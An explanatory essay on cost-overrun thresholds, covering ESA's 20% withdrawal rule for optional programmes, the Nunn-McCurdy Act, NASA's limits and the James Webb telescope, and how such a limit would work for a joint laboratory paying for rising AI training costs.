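In one of ESA's optional programmes, the other participants can outvote a state on a higher cost, but once the overrun passes 20%, that state can leave and avoid most of the remaining payments. An ITER member, by contrast, can veto a higher budget but still has to pay for construction if it leaves.

The rule is in Annex III of ESA's treaty, which came into force in October 1980. The full text is in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on the Establishment of a European Space Agency* (1981). In the version published by Slovenia's official gazette, Uradni list (2024), Annex III still governs optional programmes. The rule doesn't cover mandatory programmes, such as science, so a state that objects to their cost can stop paying for them only by leaving ESA.

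### Joining a programme

A programme can start once a majority of all ESA's member states agree that the agency should run it. Every member state is then counted as a participant unless it formally declares within three months that it isn't interested. The participants write the Declaration, which contains the indicative financial envelope against which the 20% is later measured. A state that can't accept the Declaration by its deadline drops out.

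By default, states pay in proportion to national income, with no state paying more than a quarter, but the participants can unanimously agree on other shares and often do. France, for example, supplied 65% of the money subscribed in 2022 to support the operation of the Ariane 6 rocket.

A state can refuse most easily before it joins a programme. In November 1987 a British minister objected to three large new programmes: the Ariane 5 rocket, the Columbus space station module and the Hermes spaceplane. He told Parliament that the benefits did not justify "such a huge increase", and refused to endorse the "grandiose ambitions" of Hermes (UK Parliament, 1987). Britain did not join Ariane 5, so it never needed a right to withdraw from that programme.

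### The first chance to leave

Many space programmes begin with a definition phase, in which engineers work out the design in enough detail to estimate its cost. When this phase ends, the participants must reassess the programme's cost. If the new figure is more than 20% above the indicative envelope, any participant may withdraw.

The timing is good because the states by then have an estimate based on a real design. They have also spent little, so the argument from remaining cost, which kept ITER's members paying, is still weak.

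Starting the next phase also requires a vote in which two-thirds of the participating states agree, and those states must supply at least two-thirds of the contributions. If the vote fails, any state can stop, even if the cost hasn't risen, and those that want to continue can arrange to do so. If it passes, the outvoted states must continue too.

The double majority gives large contributors a veto. With 65% of the money, France could block a new phase of a programme on its own, but it would need other states' support to start one.

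ESA uses these phases to postpone commitments. According to ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at CM22* (2022), the states promised money for the second phase of a secure communications programme, but their contributions would become binding only when they voted to start that phase. Ministers can also use a phase decision to delay or end a project. After the expected cost of the Hermes spaceplane rose during early design work, they put off the decision on full development in 1991 and abandoned the project the following year, before the spaceplane had flown.

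### Below 20% and above it

After the definition phase, the rule works in both directions.

If the envelope has to rise for any reason other than inflation, no participant may withdraw until the cumulative overrun is greater than 20%. Annex III sets no majority for raising the envelope, so the Convention's default of a simple majority of the states voting applies unless a programme's own rules set a different one. Annual budgets need approval from two-thirds of the participating states, regardless of how much each one pays.

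So a state that agreed to pay 10% of a €1,000 million programme should treat its commitment as up to €120 million. It could vote against every increase and still owe its share.

A state that stops paying loses its vote on the programme once its arrears exceed a year's contribution. Two-thirds of ESA's members can also expel a state that doesn't meet its obligations. A state that wants to leave a programme with a 15% cost overrun can leave ESA altogether, but then it has to give up every other programme too.

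Once costs exceed the limit, any participant may leave without anyone's permission. The states that want to continue consult each other, decide how to manage without those that leave, and report to the Council. Ending a programme for everyone takes a separate decision, with the same double majority of two-thirds of the states and two-thirds of the money.

A withdrawal takes effect only when the Council receives the report from the states that are staying, and Annex III sets no deadline for it. Those states could presumably use the delay to bargain with the departing state, or to approve another year's contracts while it is still a participant. The departing state could take them to arbitration, which either side can demand under ESA's treaty without the other's consent.

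### What a leaver still owes

A state that leaves keeps the rights it has already acquired, such as rights to use the results. It must still pay its share of contracts the participants have authorised for the current phase. After that it has no further rights or obligations in the programme.

Suppose ten states each pay a tenth of a programme with an envelope of €1,000 million. The estimate at completion rises to €1,250 million, an overrun of 25%, so the states are free to leave. By then they have authorised contracts worth €600 million and paid €450 million.

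If one state leaves, it has already paid €45 million and owes another €15 million for its share of the authorised contracts. Its total is €60 million, compared with €125 million if it had stayed. The other nine divide the remaining €650 million, so each pays a further €72 million instead of €65 million. If three leave, each of the other seven pays a further €93 million.

The participants can make leaving more expensive. If they all agree when they write the Declaration, a state that leaves must still pay its full share of the initial envelope. In the example, a state that left would pay €100 million in total and save only its €25 million share of the overrun. If three states left, the other seven would each pay €76 million for the remaining work instead of €93 million.

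This version seems fairer to the states that stay, because every state pays what it originally agreed to and those that leave avoid only the increase. It also makes leaving much less attractive, since a state that leaves pays for the whole original programme but gets only part of it. The clause needs unanimity, so any state that wants to be able to leave cheaply can block it, although the others may then question its intentions.

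Companies in a country that withdraws also lose out. ESA tries to give each country a share of contracts that matches its share of contributions, and within an optional programme it gives particular preference to companies from the participating states. A minister who decides to withdraw will have to explain the loss to domestic manufacturers, who may be halfway through building the hardware.

### Why the overrun has to be cumulative

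Suppose a programme with an envelope of €1,000 million rises in cost by 18% three times.

| Revision | New cost (€ million) | Rise since the last revision | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,180 | 18% | 18% |
| Second | 1,392 | 18% | 39% |
| Third | 1,643 | 18% | 64% |

Under a cumulative test, the states may leave at the second revision. If each rise were instead measured from the latest cost, every rise would be 18% and no state could leave. Ten such rises would multiply the cost by more than five without reaching the 20% limit.

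Annex III avoids most of this problem by measuring "cumulative" overruns from the initial envelope. US law deals with the same problem by keeping a programme's original baseline alongside the current one. Even if all the states accept the second revision, they can still leave later, because the cost remains 39% above the initial envelope and nothing in Annex III removes that right. This could make the programme's finances rather fragile, since a single departure raises the bill for the remaining states, which are also free to leave.

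However, the treaty allows one reset. After the definition phase, the 20% counts from the revised envelope if there is one. If the reassessment raises the envelope from €1,000 million to €1,180 million, no state can leave, because the rise is below 20%. States can then leave only if the cost exceeds €1,416 million, 20% above the revised envelope. A state that joined at €1,000 million could therefore vote against the next phase, lose, and have to stay until the cost had risen by more than 41.6%.

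There is a case for the reset, because the first figure may be little more than a guess, and it would be strange to judge a programme for ten years against a price set before anybody had designed the satellite. But the states that relied on that first estimate when they joined are the ones that most need protection if it was optimistic. The rule could easily have let them leave at the reassessment after any increase, when little money was at stake.

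A state might also dispute the reset. Annex III refers to the initial envelope "or" the revised one and doesn't specify which applies when the reassessed increase is below 20%. The revised one is the more natural reading, but a government that wanted to leave at €1,250 million could argue that the initial one still applies.

### Costs that don't count towards the 20%

Inflation is the largest exclusion. Annex III requires the Council to set up a separate procedure for revising envelopes when price levels change, and those revisions don't count towards the overrun. ESA therefore fixes each envelope in the prices of a particular year.

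The effect can be as large as the 20% limit. In ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), Britain moves €63.5 million from an Earth observation programme in 2019 prices to one in 2025 prices, where it becomes €78 million, or 23% more. So a programme approved in 2019 prices could need 23% more euros in 2025 and still have no official overrun. The table below adds this example to the earlier ones.

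| Initial envelope of €1,000 million | Exit opens above (€ million) | Increase on the first figure |
|---|---|---|
| No reset, no inflation | 1,200 | 20% |
| Reset to 1,180 after the definition phase | 1,416 | 42% |
| No reset, 23% inflation | about 1,470 | 47% |
| Reset and 23% inflation | about 1,740 | 74% |

Excluding inflation is still reasonable, because no project manager can control it and the states' tax revenues should rise with prices. But the 20% figure does not limit the amount a finance ministry might have to find.

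States also often subscribe less than the envelope. At a meeting in 2022, they promised €1,223 million for a stage of ESA's main Earth observation programme, whose envelope was €1,590 million. A 20% overrun on that envelope would bring the cost to €1,908 million, 56% more than they had promised. ESA would normally cut the work to fit the money long before costs rose that far. After the same meeting, it planned to defer or drop €100 million of exploration work.

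In 2025 the participants accepted an automatic increase in the envelope of any programme that was oversubscribed by up to 20%. The higher envelopes go into the Declarations, so they presumably become the figure against which ESA measures later overruns. This is harmless if the extra money pays for extra satellites, but if it covers a price that was too low, the increase isn't counted as an overrun.

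### Where the rule came from

Before ESA, European governments built rockets together through an organisation called ELDO. Britain supplied the first stage of its launcher, France the second and Germany the third. The cost soon rose far above the original estimate. In 1966 Britain, the largest contributor, threatened to leave, and the others persuaded it to stay by cutting its share of the cost from about 39% to 27%. Britain later refused to pay for further increases. ELDO never put a satellite into orbit in its decade of work (Krige and Russo, 1994, *Reflections on Europe in Space*), and the governments cancelled its rocket programme in 1973.

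ESA's founders signed its Convention two years later, and the new agency took over ELDO's rights and obligations. Annex III doesn't explain the choice of 20%, but the rule seems to be a response to ELDO's troubles. Governments can't threaten to withdraw over every small increase, and the programme can continue if one withdraws after a large increase.

Spacelab, a laboratory that flew inside the American space shuttle, was an early example of the kind of overrun the founders had in mind. It cost about $800 million, around 40% more than the first estimate (Russo 1997, *Big Technology, Little Science*). Germany paid about 55% and Italy, the next largest contributor, about 16%. Spacelab began under a 1973 agreement, so it isn't a direct test of Annex III, and some of the 40% may have been inflation. But the states did finish it, and the first mission flew in November 1983, nearly four years late.

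Most of ESA's members were later reluctant to pay for a long series of experiments, partly because the overrun had made development so expensive and partly because NASA offered European users no discount on shuttle flights. Europe therefore had little money to use the laboratory it had built, which was designed for at least 50 flights. CERN's research suffered in a similar way after 2002.

### How states deal with overruns in practice

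There is no well-known case of a state leaving an ESA programme under the 20% rule. The possibility of leaving may still influence private negotiations, but the history of ESA's rocket programmes suggests that governments have found other ways to limit what they pay.

One option is for states to agree on a ceiling for the overrun. At the 2022 ministerial meeting, seven states announced the most they would pay towards a cost overrun on a programme supporting Ariane 5 in its last years of operation.

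| State | Ceiling (€ million, 2019 prices) |
|---|---|
| Germany | 12.82 |
| France | 9.63 |
| Belgium | 3.39 |
| Switzerland | 2.31 |
| Spain | 1.60 |
| Netherlands | 1.25 |
| Sweden | 0.89 |
| Total | 31.89 |

These ceilings apply to the rocket's operation, not its much larger development programme. ESA doesn't compare the overrun with the programme's envelope in these tables, so they don't show whether it had passed 20%. They do show that each government named a maximum in advance, which Annex III doesn't provide for. Under Annex III, a state can either pay its share or leave, while a ceiling lets it stay and know the most it could have to pay.

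Another way is to pay for the extra work through a new programme. A more powerful version of Ariane 5 failed on its maiden flight in December 2002. In *The Ariane-5 ECA Heavy-Lift Launcher*, Berkes describes the recovery as a joint effort by ESA, the French space agency and industry. Ministers agreed in Paris in May 2003 to spend €970 million on Ariane 5's recovery and on preparing future launchers.

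A dispute over how to divide the work then held up the money. Moxon reported in FlightGlobal that three programmes were at risk, and ESA said "there will be no Ariane" if the states didn't settle the dispute at their next meeting. Governments must actively agree to provide new money, so they can bargain over it well before any overrun reaches 20%.

Ariane 6 has also been funded through several separate budgets. In 2015 officials put the cost of development up to the first flight at €3.215 billion, excluding the new launch pad, according to SpaceNews. If that figure had been the envelope, states could have withdrawn once costs exceeded €3.858 billion, and leaving out the pad would have made this threshold harder to reach. At the 2025 meeting, eight states added €311 million, in 2017 prices, to a programme for the transition to Ariane 6. They and others also subscribed about €1 billion to a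 new programme that supports the rocket's operation.

The 20% test applies to each of these programmes separately, so a government's total spending on Ariane 6 could rise by much more than 20% without ever giving it the right to leave any of them. ESA may have good reasons for keeping the programmes apart, since designing a rocket and operating one are different jobs. CERN's managers had similar freedom over how to divide costs in 2001, when the size of the LHC's overrun depended on which budget they charged the prototypes to.

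Annex III exempts only price-level variations from the 20%. When Ariane 6 ran over budget, ESA began an audit to separate problems due to Covid-19 from those for which its contractors were responsible, de Selding reported in *ESA estimates Ariane 6 cost overrun, Covid and non-Covid*. The audit could help decide whether governments or companies paid, but both kinds of overrun would count towards the 20%.

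States can also reduce their commitment to one programme by moving money to others. By the end of the 2022 meeting, Britain had subscribed about €178 million to TRUTHS, a climate satellite that was mostly its own project. In 2025 it transferred €78 million of this to other Earth observation programmes (both figures in 2019 prices). The Czech Republic and Greece moved smaller sums.

ESA records these as transfers, which the participants approve where necessary, and not as withdrawals because of an overrun. A transfer is easier for everyone to accept than an exit because the money stays within ESA and Britain can expect contracts from the programmes that receive it. The lock-in below 20% is therefore less binding than Annex III suggests, at least for a state whose partners are willing to let it leave.

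### Capping contributions instead

The founding conventions of two research facilities in Germany instead cap what each state contributes to construction, and a state pays more only if it consents. The facilities are the European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, and FAIR, a particle accelerator complex still under construction in Darmstadt.

Here is what a state with a 10% share would pay under each rule, using the earlier programme, which has a €1,000 million envelope and €600 million of authorised contracts.

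| Rule | Cost rises to 1,150 | Cost rises to 1,500, state pays its share | Cost rises to 1,500, state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESA's normal rule | 115 | 150 | 60 |
| ESA's rule with the full-envelope clause | 115 | 150 | 100 |
| Capped contribution | 100, or 115 if it agrees | 150 | 100 |

After a large overrun, a reluctant state pays the same €100 million under the full-envelope clause as under the cap. The cap is better for the state, because it remains a member and gets the finished machine. The two rules differ more after a small overrun. If costs rise by 15%, ESA's participants have to share the increase, so the programme can continue. Under a cap, nobody has to pay the extra €150 million, and any overrun leaves the project short of money.

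The European XFEL's partners planned to spend €1,082 million on construction, and the final cost was about €1.25 billion, both in 2005 prices. Under ESA's rule, an increase of roughly 15% would not have let any partner leave.

FAIR has had much more trouble. When states signed its convention in 2010, the first version was supposed to cost €1,027 million in 2005 prices. In 2015, after a review, the partners set a new ceiling of about €1.26 billion, 23% higher. Even that was far too low, and the expected total has since passed €3 billion in current prices. (Inflation explains part of the difference.)

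Germany has supplied most of the extra money. It pays about 70% of the original cost, hosts the machine, and would be left with a huge unfinished building site if the work stopped. The other partners could refuse to pay more and be fairly confident that Germany would pay instead. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany suspended cooperation with Russia, the second-largest partner. FAIR then adopted a plan to open in stages, starting with a smaller set of experiments and postponing other parts of the machine.

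The cap protected the smaller partners' budgets, as they intended. It did little to control the cost, because the host government paid for the increases and was the partner least able to withdraw. A project without such a host would probably have had to shrink or stop much sooner.

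## Do overrun thresholds stop projects or only force a review?

Few intergovernmental projects have had an overrun threshold, so their history can't show what such a rule usually does. The United States has far more experience with these thresholds. Since 1982, the Nunn-McCurdy Act has set cost limits for major weapons programmes. Dozens have exceeded them, and most continued after a review.

### How the Nunn-McCurdy Act works

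The law compares a weapon's unit cost with its baseline. The broader of its two measures divides all spending on development, production and construction by the number of weapons. Schwartz and O'Connor (2016), in *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a guide for members of Congress, give these limits:

| Type of breach | Rise over the current baseline | Rise over the original baseline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
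| Significant | 15% | 30% | The Defense Department notifies Congress |
| Critical | 25% | 50% | The department must end the programme unless the Secretary of Defense certifies it |

Reaching either percentage is enough. The law uses constant prices, so general inflation doesn't count, as at ESA.

After a critical breach, the secretary has 60 days from the department's cost report to certify the programme. The secretary must state that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job, that the new estimate is reasonable and that the managers can control further growth. The secretary must also state that the programme matters more than the ones that will lose money to pay for it. This last condition is useful because somebody has to work out what the overrun will displace.

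The department must then restructure a certified programme and withdraw its approval to proceed. Until the programme is approved again, every new contract needs special permission.

Congress originally intended the law mainly to inform it about overruns. Representative Dave McCurdy expected bad publicity to make senior officials ask whether a programme was still worth its new price. Senator John Tower was unimpressed and compared the reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". In 2009 Congress made termination the default, partly because programmes continued despite chronic overruns.

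### Why Congress added the original baseline

Until 2006 the law applied only to overruns against the current baseline, which the department could revise. Programmes could avoid reporting a breach by rebaselining shortly before their overrun reached 15%, according to a Department of Defense definition. The word "cumulative" in ESA's rule mostly removes this weakness.

Congress therefore added the limits of 30% and 50% over the original baseline. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) counts 7 breaches for 2004 and 17 for 2005, the first year of reports under the new test. Of those 17, 13 were breaches of the original baseline. The new test exposed earlier overruns that rebaselining had hidden.

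However, the department can replace the original baseline after a critical breach. Congress also treated the latest baseline as the original for programmes that were already more than 50% over in January 2006.

The percentages do not seem to have changed since. The defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, reorganised military procurement, raised several financial thresholds and deleted dozens of old provisions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*. But a copy of the U.S. Code's *Cost Growth—Unit Cost Reports (Nunn-McCurdy)* from March 2026 still has the 15% limit.

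### How many programmes stop

GAO found that 47 of 134 major programmes, about a third, had at least one breach between 1997 and 2009. Eighteen had more than one, and a satellite system for detecting missile launches had four. The table adds more recent figures from Schwartz and O'Connor and from the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). The periods overlap, so the rows can't be added together.

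| Period | Breaches | Of which critical | Programmes ended after a critical breach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2009 | 74 | 39 | 2 | GAO |
| 2007–2015 | 37 | 24 | 3 | Schwartz and O'Connor |
| 2012–2021 | 24 | 12 | no figure | Congressional Research Service |

GAO lists five more programmes that ended after some kind of breach, but could not tell whether the breach was the reason. One of the five, a presidential helicopter, is among the three in the second row.

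The Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter is one of the clearer cases of an overrun threshold stopping a project. The Army had planned to adapt a commercial helicopter, but the commercial market it was relying on never appeared. In 2008 the programme had a critical breach, and the Pentagon cancelled it within months.

Making termination the default in 2009 does not appear to have changed much. Schwartz and O'Connor found that only two of about 20 critical breaches under the new rule had led to termination by 2016. That is a slightly higher rate than before, but there are too few cases to draw a conclusion from the difference.

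Critics such as POGO, a watchdog group, cite the low number of cancellations as evidence that the law isn't working (POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*). They have a point about who decides, because the Secretary of Defense certifies programmes that the secretary's own department wants, and Congress doesn't have to vote. But the number of cancellations is a poor measure of the quality of the reviews, since even an honest review would let many programmes continue. More than half of the breaches from 2007 to 2015 came after production had begun, when the remaining cost may well have been less than the weapons were worth.

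### Sentinel

The law's largest recent case is Sentinel, a nuclear missile that will replace the Minuteman III. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that its unit cost had risen by at least 37%. That July the Pentagon put the programme's total cost at about $141 billion, 81% above the 2020 estimate of $78 billion. It certified Sentinel to continue but withdrew its approval for full development.

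In *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, Hadley (2026) attributes most of the trouble to the buildings and silos. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the old silos, but many were too worn or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025 it decided to build 450 new ones, and it may have to buy land for 120 of them.

The breach led to a change of plan, but the review has taken a long time. The new cost figures were still not ready in September 2026 (Aviation Week, *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*). On 5 December an official said the new approval was near (Wolfe, 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*). Work on the missile has continued during the review, and the Air Force plans the first test flights for 2027 (Stassis, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight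 testing*).

Nearly three years after the breach, Sentinel has no new approved baseline, much like ITER since 2024. When it gets one, later overruns will probably be measured from that baseline. If the new figure is close to $141 billion for the same number of missiles, the next critical breach would come at about $176 billion, more than twice the 2020 estimate.

### NASA's limits and the James Webb telescope

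NASA has had its own limits since 2005, and they give Congress a larger role. If a project's development cost rises by 15%, or a major milestone slips by six months, NASA must notify Congress and analyse the alternatives. If the cost rises by more than 30% and Congress does not reauthorise the project within 18 months of NASA reporting the problem, NASA can then spend money on it only to close it down.

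Unlike the Pentagon's rule, this rule stops the project if Congress does nothing. However, a specific appropriation for the project counts as authorisation, so Congress can reapprove the project through its ordinary annual budget, without a separate vote on the full price.

The James Webb Space Telescope far exceeded the 30% limit. In 2009 NASA's baseline put the telescope's lifetime cost at $5.0 billion, with a launch in 2014. The following year an independent panel found that it would cost at least $6.5 billion, and blamed poor budgeting and management rather than the technology. NASA then replanned the project, and the 2011 baseline put the lifetime cost at $8.8 billion, with a launch in 2018. The development cost, which is what the law measures, had risen by about 140%, from $2.6 billion to $6.2 billion.

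In July 2011 a House subcommittee tried to stop the telescope by proposing a budget with no money for it. NASA had spent roughly $3.5 billion by then, so finishing it would cost about as much as the whole telescope was once expected to cost. But that November Congress provided about $530 million for the next year and capped development costs at $8 billion.

The cap mattered more than the percentages because rebaselining doesn't change a fixed sum. In 2018 NASA raised the lifetime cost to $9.7 billion and delayed the launch to 2021. The new cost was 95% above the 2009 baseline but only 9% above the 2011 one, so the 30% rule did not apply. But development would now cost $8.8 billion, which exceeded the cap, so NASA needed Congress to raise it. Congress did so in early 2019, and the telescope launched in December 2021.

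### Has the law reduced cost growth?

The best test would be to compare similar programmes with and without the law, but this is difficult because Congress applied it to all major weapons programmes at once. Researchers have had to compare earlier years with later ones, and two of them reached different answers.

In *The Impact of Economic Factors and Acquisition Reforms*, Smirnoff (2006) analysed contracts from 186 programmes between 1970 and 2002. The model allowed for changes in the defence budget, mergers among contractors, unexpected inflation, wars and three other reforms. After the Nunn-McCurdy Act, overruns were about 9 percentage points lower on fixed-price contracts and 8 points lower on production contracts. Smirnoff found no significant effect on research contracts or on those where the government reimburses a company's costs.

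This is weak evidence that the law caused the improvement. The model represents the law by a variable that switches on in 1982, so anything else that changed around then and isn't in the model could produce the same result. The model also links a 1990 law on training procurement staff with overruns 13 points higher on fixed-price contracts. Smirnoff suspected this might be a coincidence, and the Nunn-McCurdy result might be one too.

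*Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2018) compares growth in unit cost across defence programmes, grouped by when they entered full development between the mid-1960s and 2009. It calculates growth as if each programme had bought the planned number of weapons, and adjusts for programme length and how tight defence budgets were. Average growth fell from 74% to 37% after reforms in 1969 required more work to prove a technology before full development. Later reforms, up to 2009, brought no further significant reduction.

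McNicol's study uses a measure closer to the one in the law, so it is probably the better guide. It can't isolate the effect of the Nunn-McCurdy Act either, because it compares whole periods of policy. Other changes could have hidden a small benefit from the law, but a large reduction in cost growth should have been visible.

McNicol's breakdown of the remaining growth suggests why it wasn't. Costs rose by an average of 37% across 45 programmes that entered full development between 1987 and 2002. About 21 percentage points came from unrealistic baselines, 12 from decisions to add capabilities, and only about 4 from poor management and outside events. A limit on later growth can do little about an unrealistic baseline, unless it leads people to set a better one.

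### Ways around the limit

There is little sign that managers often pad their first estimates to avoid breaching a 15% limit. GAO had found earlier that programmes often underestimated development costs at the start, in some cases by 30 to 40%. Competition for money probably explains this, since a programme with a high price may never begin. Padding seems more likely after a programme has survived a breach and its managers want to avoid another.

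A limit on unit cost guards against scope cuts better than ESA's total envelope does. If the telescope's states spend their €1,100 million on 88 dishes instead of 100, they stay within the envelope, but each dish costs €12.5 million instead of €11 million, an increase of 13.6%.

Even so, managers can influence the average. The Marine Corps reportedly cut its order for new AH-1Z attack helicopters from 105 to 58, and the programme manager said this was to avoid a critical breach. The programme was also upgrading older helicopters, presumably at a lower cost per aircraft, so buying fewer new ones would have lowered the average cost.

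A programme can also breach a unit-cost threshold while its total cost falls. The Army cut its order for Excalibur artillery shells from 30,000 to 6,264 because it needed fewer. The programme's total cost fell by 36%, but the unit cost nearly tripled because the development cost was spread over fewer shells. Congress has since relaxed the consequences of breaches of this kind.

Whether a cost increase breaches a threshold can depend on what counts as a programme. ESA's members pay for Ariane 6 through several programmes, each with its own 20% test. The US Navy instead grouped the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers with later ships in a single programme. By 2016 the estimated costs of those two ships had risen by 23% and 24% since the 2008 budget, but the programme as a whole had no breach. The Pentagon can also move a programme into a lower category that the law doesn't cover, as it did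 when the unit cost of a small bomb rose by 17% after a cut in numbers.

CERN's Council learned of the LHC's extra costs only after managers had spent months reviewing them, and American law allows similar delays. Up to 255 days can pass between when a manager first has good reason to suspect a critical breach and the secretary's certification. The Pentagon argues that early warnings can be wrong and that its leaders need time to find savings before they declare a breach. That is reasonable for a few weeks, but contractors keep spending during the delay.

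The evidence for these methods, unlike that for rebaselining, consists mostly of individual cases, so nobody knows how common they are.

### Can a limit work before anyone reaches it?

Defenders of overrun limits can reply that counting breaches leaves out the ones the limits prevented. If a manager cuts costs at a 12% overrun to avoid a review at 15%, the limit has worked and there is no breach to count. Even the AH-1Z might be an example of a limit working, if the Marines could do without the extra helicopters.

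By 2011 the Pentagon's Joint Staff was reviewing some programmes once their costs were 10% over the current baseline or 25% over the original one. Officials told GAO that the reviews could prevent critical breaches, but that it was too early to know whether they did.

Breaches fell from about 5.7 a year between 1997 and 2009 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. Deterrence may have contributed, but Schwartz and O'Connor also mention tight budgets, fewer new programmes and better cost estimates, and say that few analysts credit the law. Some newer programmes also use a faster procurement route that the law doesn't cover.

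A more convincing sign would be an unusual number of programmes with overruns just below 15%. GAO's counts can't show this because they include only programmes that crossed a limit. Even such a cluster would not prove that managers had controlled their costs, since some might have cut useful work or delayed reporting cost increases.

Deterrence would probably be weaker in an intergovernmental project. The Pentagon runs many large programmes, so its officials can see what happened to the last one that breached its threshold. An international laboratory may have only one large project and reach its threshold only once, so its managers will have no earlier case to learn from.

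## What would a 20% limit do when AI training costs keep rising?

A particle physics laboratory may build one very large machine in a generation, whereas a leading AI company trains a new flagship model every year or so and often spends much more on it than on the last. A joint AI laboratory that followed the same pattern as the company would face overruns on individual training runs and cost escalation from one run to the next. ESA's 20% limit would not suit either problem very well. Ordinary engineering trouble can push a single run past the limit. Escalation would either pass it within about two months or never count as an overrun, depending on what the states had approved.

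### What training costs now

As of July 2026, the most expensive AI training run with a public estimate had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts these estimates, which come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. They count the cost of the chips only for the part of their working life that the run uses up.

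Training costs are growing 3.5× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The computing used in frontier runs grows fivefold each year, while a dollar spent on chips buys 49% more computing each year. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives about 3.4, close to Epoch's figure. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found slower growth of 2.4× a year since 2016. Poleg's tenfold rise also implies only about 2× a year, perhaps because companies now publish too little about their largest runs for anyone to estimate the cost.

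The final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of the cost. Companies also pay for experiments, artificial training data and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies.

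Anthropic, the maker of Claude, spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported Anthropic's total computing bill for the first half of 2026, which includes serving customers. The third quarter alone cost nearly $10 billion, and the company's computing costs are growing 4× a year, compared with 3× at OpenAI (Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*). OpenAI's president has testified that the company will spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

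A laboratory that wanted its own computing cluster would need far more money at the start. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The $38 billion is more than Europe expects to spend on its whole share of ITER. Such a data centre takes about two years to build.

### When one run costs too much

The price of a run depends on four numbers, which Denain and Wu combine like this:

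cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Operations are the calculations needed to train the model, and peak speed is how many a chip can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

Suppose the states approve a training run of 10^27 operations, about twice the size of Grok 4's, the largest on Epoch AI's list of key findings. Each chip peaks at 10^15 operations per second and costs $2 an hour. At 40% utilisation, the run takes 694 million chip-hours and costs $1.39 billion. At 32%, it takes 868 million chip-hours and costs $1.74 billion, an overrun of 25%. With 200,000 chips, the lower utilisation would lengthen the run from 145 days to 181.

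The overrun depends only on the ratio of planned to achieved utilisation, 40/32. The run would reach a 20% limit if utilisation fell to 33.3%, which leaves little room for error because nobody knows the figure precisely before the run begins. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% and rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Their chips were a version with slower connections, so 40% is plausible for better ones. Across their ranges, the same run could cost from $1.2 billion to $5.6 billion.

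Other things can go wrong too. The table changes one part of the plan at a time, except in the third row.

| What happens | Cost ($ billion) | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| The run goes to plan | 1.39 | 0% |
| Utilisation is 32% | 1.74 | 25% |
| Utilisation is 32%, and the extra chip-hours cost $3 each | 1.91 | 37.5% |
| All chip-hours cost $2.50 | 1.74 | 25% |
| Engineers find a fault halfway through and restart from the 20% point | 1.81 | 30% |
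| A tenth of the operations run at 10% utilisation | 1.81 | 30% |
| 200,000 rented chips wait two months for electricity | 1.96 | 41% |

The third row is realistic because a laboratory that runs late has to find more chips at short notice. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments. According to its share prospectus, such computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year contracts (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

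The row with 10% utilisation could result from a change of method. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, uses chips much less efficiently than ordinary training. If researchers moved a tenth of the planned operations to reinforcement learning, the run would cost 30% more for the same number of operations. The states might consider this an overrun even if the researchers thought it produced a better model.

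Falling chip prices can hide bad engineering. If utilisation is 32% instead of 40%, but chips cost $1.60 an hour instead of $2, the training run costs exactly what the states approved.

Ordinary problems would often push a single training run past a 20% limit and force a review. The states could prevent this by budgeting a large contingency, but then a well-run project would have hundreds of millions of dollars to spare.

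The limit would barely constrain a single run if the envelope covered the whole research programme instead. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, a programme with a $1.39 billion run would spend about $14.5 billion on computing, and a 25% overrun on the run would add 2.4% to that total. The run would breach the limit on its own only if it cost about three times its budget, or nearly twice its budget at MiniMax's ratio. Managers could also charge a failed run to general research, much as CERN's managers had planned to do with the LHC's magnet prototypes.

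### When the next run is bigger

If annual spending grows by a factor of g each year, it passes 120% of its starting level after ln(1.2)/ln(g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Measure | Growth factor per year | Time to pass 120% | Increase over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costliest known run since GPT-4 | about 2 | 3.2 months | 41% |
| Training costs, older estimate | 2.4 | 2.5 months | 55% |
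| OpenAI's computing costs | 3 | 2.0 months | 73% |
| Training costs, newest estimate | 3.5 | 1.7 months | 87% |
| Anthropic's computing costs | 4 | 1.6 months | 100% |

ITER's Council usually meets in June and November. If a council met every six months, spending at the newest rate would rise by 87% between meetings, enough for three successive increases of 20%. Spending would take at least six months to rise by 20% only if it grew by no more than 44% a year, and even the slowest rate in the table is more than twice that.

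In the formula, spending rises smoothly, but at a laboratory that trained one large model a year it would jump with each run. If training costs grew 3.5× a year, the second run would cost 250% more than the first.

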